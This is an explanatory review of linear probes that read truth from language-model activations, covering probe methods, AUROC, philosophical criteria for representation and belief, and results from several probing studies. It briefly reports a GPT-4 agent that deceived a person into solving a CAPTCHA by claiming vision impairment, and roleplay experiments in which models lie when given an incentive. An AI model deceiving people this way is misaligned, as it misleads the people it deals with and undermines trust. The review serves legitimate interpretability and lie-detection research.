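# Linear probes for truth in language models, across model families and training checkpoints

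## What a linear probe is and what its score means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for a piece of text at one stage of processing. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a prediction about the text. If the predictions are accurate on text not used in training, the activations contain information about the predicted property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers have trained probes to predict parts of speech, the sentiment of film reviews and the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. In recent years, many have trained probes to predict whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true.

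Interest in linear probes for truth is partly practical, because language models produce falsehoods, and not always out of ignorance. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case documented by OpenAI in which a GPT-4 agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be vision-impaired. If people could reliably read truth from a model's activations, they would have a check that does not depend on the model's own answers. Researchers dispute whether linear probes provide one, and much of the dispute is about what a high score means.

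### From a sentence to a vector

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. The model turns each token into a vector and sends the eight vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the token's existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute probabilities for the next token.

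*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The Paris sentence produces 8 × 32 = 256 activation vectors in that model, and a typical probe takes one of them as input.

Information in the model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, which limits the choice of token to probe. The activation at "Paris" cannot reflect whether this particular sentence is true, because the model has not yet reached "France". "France" is the earliest candidate, and most studies use the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop by copying activations from a run on a true sentence into a run on a false one and 

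checking where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. They also found that activations at the last word sometimes varied mainly with which word it was, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. The full stop does not always work either. In Llama-2-70B, its activation contained the relevant information for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary.

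The choice of layer is harder. Some researchers choose one layer by swapping activations as above. Others compute, for each layer, how far apart the true and false groups are relative to the spread within each group, and use the layer with the highest ratio. Poulis and colleagues computed this ratio for nine tasks, from single facts about cities to arithmetic with three operations. It peaked at different layers for different tasks, so they fitted a separate probe at every layer.

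### Two ways to find a direction

Write $h$ for the activation and $\mu$ for the average activation in the training data. A logistic-regression probe computes

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ to maximize the probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels. Geometrically, $w$ defines a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Researchers call it a truth direction because they found it using true and false labels, but it may track something other than truth.

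A difference-in-means probe needs no such search. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the mean of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

Here the activations already have the overall mean subtracted. Marks and Tegmark, who call this a mass-mean probe, also give a corrected version:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^{T} \Sigma^{-1} h)$$

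$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each group's own mean, so it measures how the entries vary together for reasons other than the label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a group. The corrected probe is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that it points in the same direction as a logistic regression probe if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

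The uncorrected probe can point in a quite different direction, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose activations have only two entries. A true statement moves the activation by (1, 0) and a false one by (−1, 0). The familiarity of the city also moves it, by (3, 3) for a well-known city and (−3, −3) for an obscure one. Familiarity is unrelated to truth in this dataset, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, so it also changes the first entry.

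| Statement | Activation | Score with θ = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, well-known city | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| True, obscure city | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
| False, well-known city | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| False, obscure city | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves the activation. But with the cut-off at zero, this direction classifies only two of the four statements correctly, because familiarity affects the score more than truth does. Logistic regression tends towards the direction that separates the groups by the widest margin, here that of (1, −1). This direction is at right angles to familiarity, so familiarity doesn't affect the score and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

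The covariance correction leads to nearly the same place. Four points are too few for $\Sigma$ to have an inverse, but with independent noise of variance 1 in each entry $\Sigma$ becomes

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the corrected direction is proportional to (10, −9).

So the best classifier and the best estimate of the direction can be two different vectors. This matters when researchers edit activations. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement about a well-known city gives (4, 3), the activation of a true statement about a well-known city. Moving the same statement along (1, −1) until its logistic-regression score matches that of a true statement gives (3, 2), which in this toy example is a true statement about a somewhat less familiar city, so the edit has changed familiarity as well as truth. This may partly explain why difference-in-means directions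 mostly had a larger effect than logistic-regression directions when Marks and Tegmark used both to alter a model's answers. They apply the covariance correction only to test statements from the training dataset, since other data may have a different covariance.

Both methods need labels, but contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair have scores that are far apart and add up to one, as the probabilities of opposites do. The procedure doesn't identify which end of the direction is "true", so a researcher has to determine that afterwards.

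### Reading an AUROC

Many studies report a probe's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The table above contains four pairs of a true and a false statement. The difference-in-means probe gives one true statement a score of 8, which is higher than both false ones, and the other a score of −4, which is higher than −8 but lower than 4. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

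A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 has still found structure in the activations, and a score near 0 takes as much structure as a score near 1. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The probes had picked up some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

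AUROC also doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. If 5 is added to every logistic-regression score in the table, the ranking is still perfect, but a cut-off at zero now labels all four statements true. Scores could shift like this whenever a probe is applied to text in a new format. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted to plain statements still usually ranked true above false when the same kind of statement appeared inside a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. These AUROCs don't show whether a threshold chosen on plain text would also have worked in the chat format.

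### What "true" covers

In most of this work, "true" means factually correct and applies to a declarative statement that the model receives as input. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false in this sense. Marks and Tegmark exclude several related notions. They do not treat a question followed by an answer ("What country is Paris in? France") as true or false, although other researchers do probe for correct answering. They also exclude insincerity, such as saying "I like that plan" without liking it, which is deceptive whatever the facts about the plan. Finally, they exclude compliance with instructions, which can produce a falsehood, as when a model is told to answer incorrectly and replies that Paris is in Egypt.

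Poulis and colleagues study only input statements, but they include sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", which the model has to compute rather than just recall. Other research looks for directions that track whether the model's own output is correct. Probes for output correctness and probes for input truth may or may not find the same thing.

The statements used to train and test a truth probe have to be simple and uncontroversial for their labels to be beyond dispute, but most educated people also accept nearly every true statement of this kind. Changing the probing method does not solve this problem. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A high score on statements about capital cities is equally good evidence that the probe has found a direction that represents consensus.

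### Decoded, represented, used, believed

Writers on truth probes often conflate four claims: that a probe can decode truth from the model's activations, that the model represents truth, that the model uses that representation, and that the model believes what the probe decodes. Evidence for one claim is not enough to establish the next.

A probe's score directly supports the claim that the label can be decoded from the activations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes this claim precise using information theory. If half the statements are true, the uncertainty about the label is one bit. A probe's expected loss on new statements cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. If that loss is 0.2 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. Because this is a lower bound,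 a poor score does not show that the information is absent. The activations may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

Even this claim holds only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the property, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues. Its best example is a small model trained on records of Othello games, which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% on the same model. The information was in linear form, but the black and white probes were trained to detect the wrong property. A probe can also score well by memorising individual words, so researchers use control tasks with random labels, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026)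 describes.

How strongly successful decoding supports a claim of representation depends on one's theory of representation. In one philosophical tradition, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws out the connection to probing: if that theory is right, a successful probe is already strong evidence of representation. But the simplest version of the theory implies that no state could ever represent the facts wrongly, because for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that Paris is in France only if Paris is in France.

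Machine-learning papers often call any activation a "representation", but explaining a model's behaviour requires a stricter sense of the word, for which Harding proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks, because philosophers still disagree about the details, and pairs each with an experiment.

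To test whether an activation contains information about a property, researchers use the probe itself. To test whether the model uses that information, they edit the activation so that every plausible probe for the property predicts it with less confidence, keep the rest of the activation as intact as they can, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about singular and plural brings both to 50%, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something else. To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct an activation that seems to have the property wrong and check whether the output improves.

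*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to Harding's criteria. The first is that they are relative to a task, so the same activations might represent a property during one task but not another, which makes explanations less general. The second is that a misrepresentation criterion is unnecessary, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. The first objection seems weightier for truth probes, since researchers hope a single reading will work whatever the model is doing.

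A high probe score misleads most easily about whether the model uses the information the probe finds. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an activation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately at positions where swapping activations no longer changed the model's answer. In middle layers, swaps changed the answer at positions where probes recovered little information about the count.

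Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a comparable test on a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network built for the purpose, to split the activation into 16,384 candidate features. They then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The study is small, covering one layer in one model under an instruction to deceive, and most of the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts. But it shows that a probe's largest weights are a poor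 guide to which features drive the output, even when the direction as a whole has an effect.

Belief is the strongest of the four claims. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for it in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded verdicts to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This requirement is too weak on its own, as Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work on non-linear probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, where accuracy on a dataset of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once negated statements were introduced.

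Coherence means that a probe should give paraphrases the same verdict, give a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, and also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Too many properties other than truth pass this test. For example, "most Westerners believe it" is nearly as coherent as "it is true". This is their objection to contrast-consistent search.

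Uniformity requires that the same way of decoding work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein present this criterion as pragmatic. A model could track truth with a different direction for every topic, but then a probe fitted on topics where the answers are known would not help on topics where they are unknown. The last criterion, use, requires that the model draw on the representation when it produces its output. This is harder to check for belief than for grammar, because true beliefs can help a system deceive as much as they help it inform, and nobody has a full account of what a model does with them.

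Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use criteria correspond to Harding's information and use. They regard a separate misrepresentation criterion as redundant, since anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong value. They leave open whether any current model meets their standards. They look at activations mainly because the usual ways of eliciting human beliefs, such as offering bets, don't work on a system that cannot collect its winnings. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the answers to new prompts. Without examining the model's internals, they conclude that talk of beliefs is useful for highly capable models.

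A probe's output can differ from the model's belief, so a model is not necessarily lying when it answers wrongly and the probe is right. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of linear probes with the models' own answers to direct questions in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On one set of true and false claims, the GPT-J probe was right 71% of the time and the model's own answers were right 50% of the time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was under one percentage point. Most disagreements arose where either the probe or the model was unsure. Disagreements in which both were confident and the probe was right were common only on the set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors.

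### The open models

Probing requires access to activations, so researchers mostly work with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The most common families are Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, Mistral from Mistral AI and Qwen from Alibaba. Each comes in several sizes, with the number of parameters in billions given in the name, and usually in two versions. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. A post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions, and its name often ends in "Instruct" or "it". Marks and Tegmark used Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues used four post-trained models, two Llama and two Gemma.

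A result from one of these models may not hold for the next. Lee and colleagues consider this a basic difficulty for the whole field, because the models it studies keep changing. Comparing families is of limited help. Llama and Gemma differ in training text, design, size and post-training all at once, so a difference between their probes can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

Pythia, from EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, allow a cleaner comparison. Their developers publish the finished models along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Checkpoints from the same run share a design but differ in the amount of training. Researchers can use them to see when truth becomes decodable, and whether that happens before or after the model starts to answer correctly.

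The training text is also public, so researchers can investigate what the model learned a fact from. Lee and colleagues cite work by Jack Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose two terms often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Researchers can also try the same weight vector on two checkpoints of one run, because the checkpoints share a training history. Separately trained models arrange their activations along different axes, so a weight vector from Llama has no direct meaning in Gemma.

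## Probes on simple true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) started this line of work with a nonlinear classifier, a small neural network trained on a language model's activations. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, they argued that the activations reveal whether a statement is true, both for statements a user supplies and for those the model generates. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later examination of the method, reports that the network had hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and produced a number between 0 and 1. It also reports that Azaria and Mitchell used two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, and trained a separate network for each of five layers from the middle of the model to the end.

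The statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. One false statement was "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." A network might do well just by learning about one subject, so Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Accuracy remained fairly high, which suggested that the network had learned something that wasn't specific to the training topics.

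Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model with 60 layers, and at first got similar results. Their probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. Accuracy fell on negated statements, to 37 to 41% on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and 43 to 56% on negated statements about companies.

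Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of their test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%.

### How a probe can do worse than chance

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 37% needs an explanation. As a hypothetical example, suppose the activations contain no information about truth but do contain a feature for whether two names go together. The feature is +1 for Paris and France and −1 for Paris and Japan, and the word "not" has no effect on it. In affirmative statements, the names go together exactly when the statement is true, so a probe trained only on those statements learns to use this feature and labels a statement "true" whenever its score is positive.

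| Statement | Correct label | Names go together | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | True | +1 | True |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | False | −1 | False |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | False | +1 | True |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | True | −1 | False |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly (AUROC 1) and every negated statement incorrectly (AUROC 0). Its accuracy on an equal mix of the two is therefore 50%, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the probe's output was unrelated to truth.

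If the statements are affirmative, a probe that detects whether two terms are associated, rather than whether a statement is true, still passes Azaria and Mitchell's test on every new topic. Scandium is associated with the atomic number 21, just as Paris is with France.

If Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had tracked only association, their accuracy of roughly 82% on affirmative facts should have fallen to roughly 18% on negated ones. Their accuracy on negated facts was about twice that, so the probes had probably picked up a mixture of features, only some of which reverse under negation. Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that a probe could pick up, including "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would label every negated statement false and be right on half of them.

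They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, on pairs of a statement and its negation. Accuracy was between 50 and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible accuracy because the researcher chooses which end of the scale to call "true". In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. The search only requires the two statements in each pair to get opposite scores, so a detector for the word "not" meets the requirement. Burns and colleagues had proposed normalising the two groups separately to prevent this, but it didn't work here.

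### Cleaner statements

Marks and Tegmark suspected that some of the confusion came from the data. Azaria and Mitchell's collection included statements of doubtful truth, such as the claim that humans have five senses. Marks and Tegmark wrote new datasets, each with one topic and one sentence template, so that little besides the names and the truth value varies within each.

The 1,496 statements about cities follow the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." The cities all have more than 500,000 people and names that no other listed city shares. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one. The wrong countries were drawn in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been mostly true, and a probe could have learned to detect "China" instead of truth.

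Another dataset has 354 statements of the form "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous cases. Two more datasets compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "is larger than" and the other "is smaller than". Others negate the city and Spanish statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" statements, each half is true independently with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 71%, so both are true half the time. For harder tests, Marks and Tegmark borrowed three collections of more varied statements from earlier work.

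### Finding the tokens to probe

Marks and Tegmark used the swapping experiment described earlier to choose which activations to probe. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt containing two labelled city statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then replaced activations from the Chicago prompt, one at a time, with those from the Toronto prompt and recorded how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

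Replacing activations had a large effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the activation presumably identifies the city. The second was the end of the prompt, where the model's output layer already converts the activation into words like "true". The third was the end of the statement, at the last word and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark took this third place to be where the model stores whether the statement is true, and they trained their probes on the activation at the full stop, using layer 15 in the 13B model. To train the probes, they showed the model statements without the labelled examples.

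The replacement experiment shows where the information that affects the answer is located, but not what that information represents. Changing Chicago to Toronto makes the statement true, but it also makes the two place names more closely associated, so the information could reflect either change.

### Truth or close association

Marks and Tegmark next looked at the activations with principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from a single dataset formed visibly separate groups along the top two directions. Across datasets, the separation was less clear and varied with model size. In the 7B model, the number comparisons grouped by words such as "eighty". In the 13B model, they separated by truth, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in opposite directions.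 The 70B model was the only one in which both separated by truth along the same direction.

A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, true and false city statements separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions were at right angles at layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are present. One correlates with truth in both datasets. The other, which they call "close association", correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. How the datasets line up in a given layer depends on which feature is stronger there. If this is right, adding negated statements to the training data should greatly improve a probe, because close association would no longer predict the label.

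### Transfer between datasets

They tested this by training probes on one dataset, or on a dataset together with its opposite, and testing them on all the others. Adding negated city statements raised average accuracy, mostly by improving results on negated Spanish statements. This is a modest success, since the probe had now seen the word "not" in training. The more interesting result is that training on "smaller than" as well as "larger than" also raised accuracy on the other datasets, almost none of which resemble number comparisons.

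In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary with each of the three training methods Marks and Tegmark used. Associations between names can't easily explain this, because they don't determine whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. The number comparisons and the Spanish statements share almost no words and have different grammar, so the probes must have found a fairly general feature, even if it isn't exactly truth.

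Transfer was weaker in the 7B model, where the difference-in-means probe also did worse than logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. In the larger models the three were about equal, with one unexplained exception in the 70B model, where difference-in-means probes trained on cities and their negations did poorly. All these results come from the Llama-2 family.

### Adding the direction to the activations

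Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They gave the model two labelled Spanish statements and a third without a label, followed by "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the model's activations at the end of the third statement if that statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true.

They set the length of the step so that, by the probe's own scoring, the average false statement in the training data would become the average true one. Their measure of success is the normalized indirect effect, or NIE. Let $PD$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Write $PD^+$ for its average over true statements, $PD^-$ for its average over false ones, and $PD^-_*$ for the average over false statements after the edit. Then

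$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false} \to \text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

The NIE divides how far the edit moved the answers by how far apart the answers to true and false statements were before the edit. Suppose, for example, that the average is −0.6 for false statements ($PD^-$) and 0.4 for true ones ($PD^+$). If the edit raises the average for false statements to 0.25, the NIE is 0.85/1.0 = 0.85, and the model now leans towards "TRUE" on false statements nearly as much as on true ones. An NIE of 0.33 would raise the average only to −0.27, and the model would still lean towards "FALSE". For edits in the other direction, the formula swaps the roles of true and false statements.

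| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
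| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The contrast is clearest in the 13B model. With probes trained on cities and their negations, the difference-in-means direction had effects of 0.85 and 0.97, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for the logistic-regression direction. Yet the two probes classify Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap in effects was much smaller, and it was sometimes reversed for edits from true to false.

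Part of the gap may come from the length of the step. For a difference-in-means probe, the rule for setting the length gives exactly $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, the vector from the average false statement to the average true one. For logistic regression, it gives the projection of that same vector onto the probe's direction $w$:

$$\theta_{\text{LR}} = \frac{w \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

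A projection is never longer than the original vector, and at an angle of 60 degrees it is half as long. So the logistic-regression edit had a different direction and was shorter, and the NIE doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

These experiments are still the study's strongest evidence that the model uses what the probe finds, because a direction from sentences about cities changed answers about Spanish words. But Marks and Tegmark edited only Spanish statements, and two of their results are puzzling. In the 13B model, a difference-in-means direction from "larger than" statements alone had effects of 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.26 and 0.53 for the pair of datasets, although the pair gave the more accurate probe. A direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, also reached 0.70 and 0.54. A large effect on the answers therefore doesn't prove that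 a direction represents truth.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into a formula. They collected statements on six topics, including the cities and Spanish words, and negated each one. For statement $j$ in dataset $i$, let $\tau_{ij}$ be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let $p_i$ be +1 for affirmative datasets and −1 for negated ones. They approximate the activation as

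$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction: it always points from false to true. The vector $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way. Least squares gives both vectors directly from labelled data.

The formula shows when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. For affirmative statements, true and false activations differ on average by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-in-means probe points along $t_G + t_P$. For negated statements they differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. How well the probe works on negated statements depends on the product of the two:

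$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer, the product is positive and the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, the product is zero and the probe is at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Marks and Tegmark saw these three arrangements in the layers of Llama-2-13B, in the opposite order.

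Bürger and colleagues call $t_P$ a polarity-sensitive truth direction, but their data don't distinguish it from a direction for association. The product $\tau_{ij} p_i$ is +1 for true affirmative and false negated statements, and −1 for false affirmative and true negated ones. These values match the "names go together" column of the Paris table, so the two descriptions are equivalent for statements with this structure.

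The number comparisons may be evidence that $t_P$ tracks association. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, and they infer that the model doesn't always classify a statement as affirmative or negated. But association would also explain this result, since fifty-one is no more associated with sixty-seven than with sixty-eight.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions on all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They repeated the analysis on Llama-2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3-8B, and found a similar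 pair of directions in each. They fitted the directions separately for each model, so the similarity is in how the two directions are arranged, not in the vectors themselves.

Bürger and colleagues also looked for a third direction. After they averaged away the variation unrelated to truth, two principal components explained more than 60% of what remained, and adding compound statements and German translations produced no significant third component. In the raw activations, the same two components explain only about 10% of the variance, so most of the variation is unrelated to either. When they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, but it failed on other topics. Each topic apparently has its own features that correlate with truth. A probe trained on one topic can rely on those features, which is a good reason to train on several topics.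 Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional.

The paper's classifier combines $t_G$ with a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, because the two kinds need slightly different cut-offs. On new topics, its accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression. It was more consistent on unfamiliar kinds of statement. On the two sets of number comparisons, it was right 98% and 99% of the time, while logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, with a standard deviation of more than ten points between training runs.

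The probe's errors often came from a misplaced cut-off. On the city statements it made about 200 mistakes, all of them false statements labelled true, even though $t_G$ ranked every true statement above every false one.

Bürger and colleagues also tested the classifier on lies. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct play roles, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and sorted the replies by hand. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the classifier was right 94% of the time and logistic regression 79%. However, the model mostly lied when it had an incentive to and was honest otherwise, so the classifier could have scored well by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. It was right 82% of the time on honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, which counts against this explanation, but there were only six such replies.

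### The same probe at every layer

Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger and colleagues, each chose one layer per model for their main results. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of four post-trained models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that model, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards, so any of those layers would be a reasonable choice based on that score alone.

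The choice of layer makes a large difference on negated statements. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes began to rank negated statements correctly, although their training data contained none.

Poulis and colleagues then fitted the two directions from Bürger and colleagues at each layer and measured how much of the truth-related variance each explains. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. This pattern fits the product formula, which implies reversed rankings while $t_P$ is the longer vector, failure where the two are equal in length, and success once $t_G$ is longer.

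Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth in language models. The evidence is good for this model, and Marks and Tegmark's plots of Llama-2-13B show the same progression in an older one. Bürger and colleagues' choice of layers may also have led them to this stage. In every model they used roughly the layer with the highest ratio of separation to spread. Separation along either direction raises that ratio, so the criterion favors a layer where both directions are strong over a later one where only $t_G$ is. The six models may look alike partly because this criterion picked the same stage in each.

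However, the curve of explained variance covers a single model, so it doesn't show whether $t_P$ fades in Mistral or in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The sweep undermines the idea that truth always takes two dimensions, but it is consistent with the more useful half of Bürger and colleagues' claim, that there is a direction that separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". Such a direction is easier to find in the later layers.

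Poulis and colleagues' further claim that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity can't be quite right. Affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" have the same polarity, so a probe for polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them, but the early probes were nearly perfect. The activation must therefore already carry information by layer 4 about whether the city and the country match. It seems to lack the result of combining that match with the word "not", which fits the association reading better.

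### Counting and arithmetic

A city statement requires the model to recall one fact. Poulis and colleagues wrote harder tasks to see what happens when the model has to work something out. Some were equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". The false answers were off by at most ten. Other tasks required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities.

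Probes became accurate at much later layers on arithmetic and counting than on plain facts. At layer 12, where probes already did well on city statements, a probe for one-operation sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65. Counting showed a similar delay, except in a version with just two cities, where probes did as well, and as early, as on plain facts. This is probably because the model can check two cities separately without counting. Probes did worse with three cities, and adding a fourth or fifth made little further difference.

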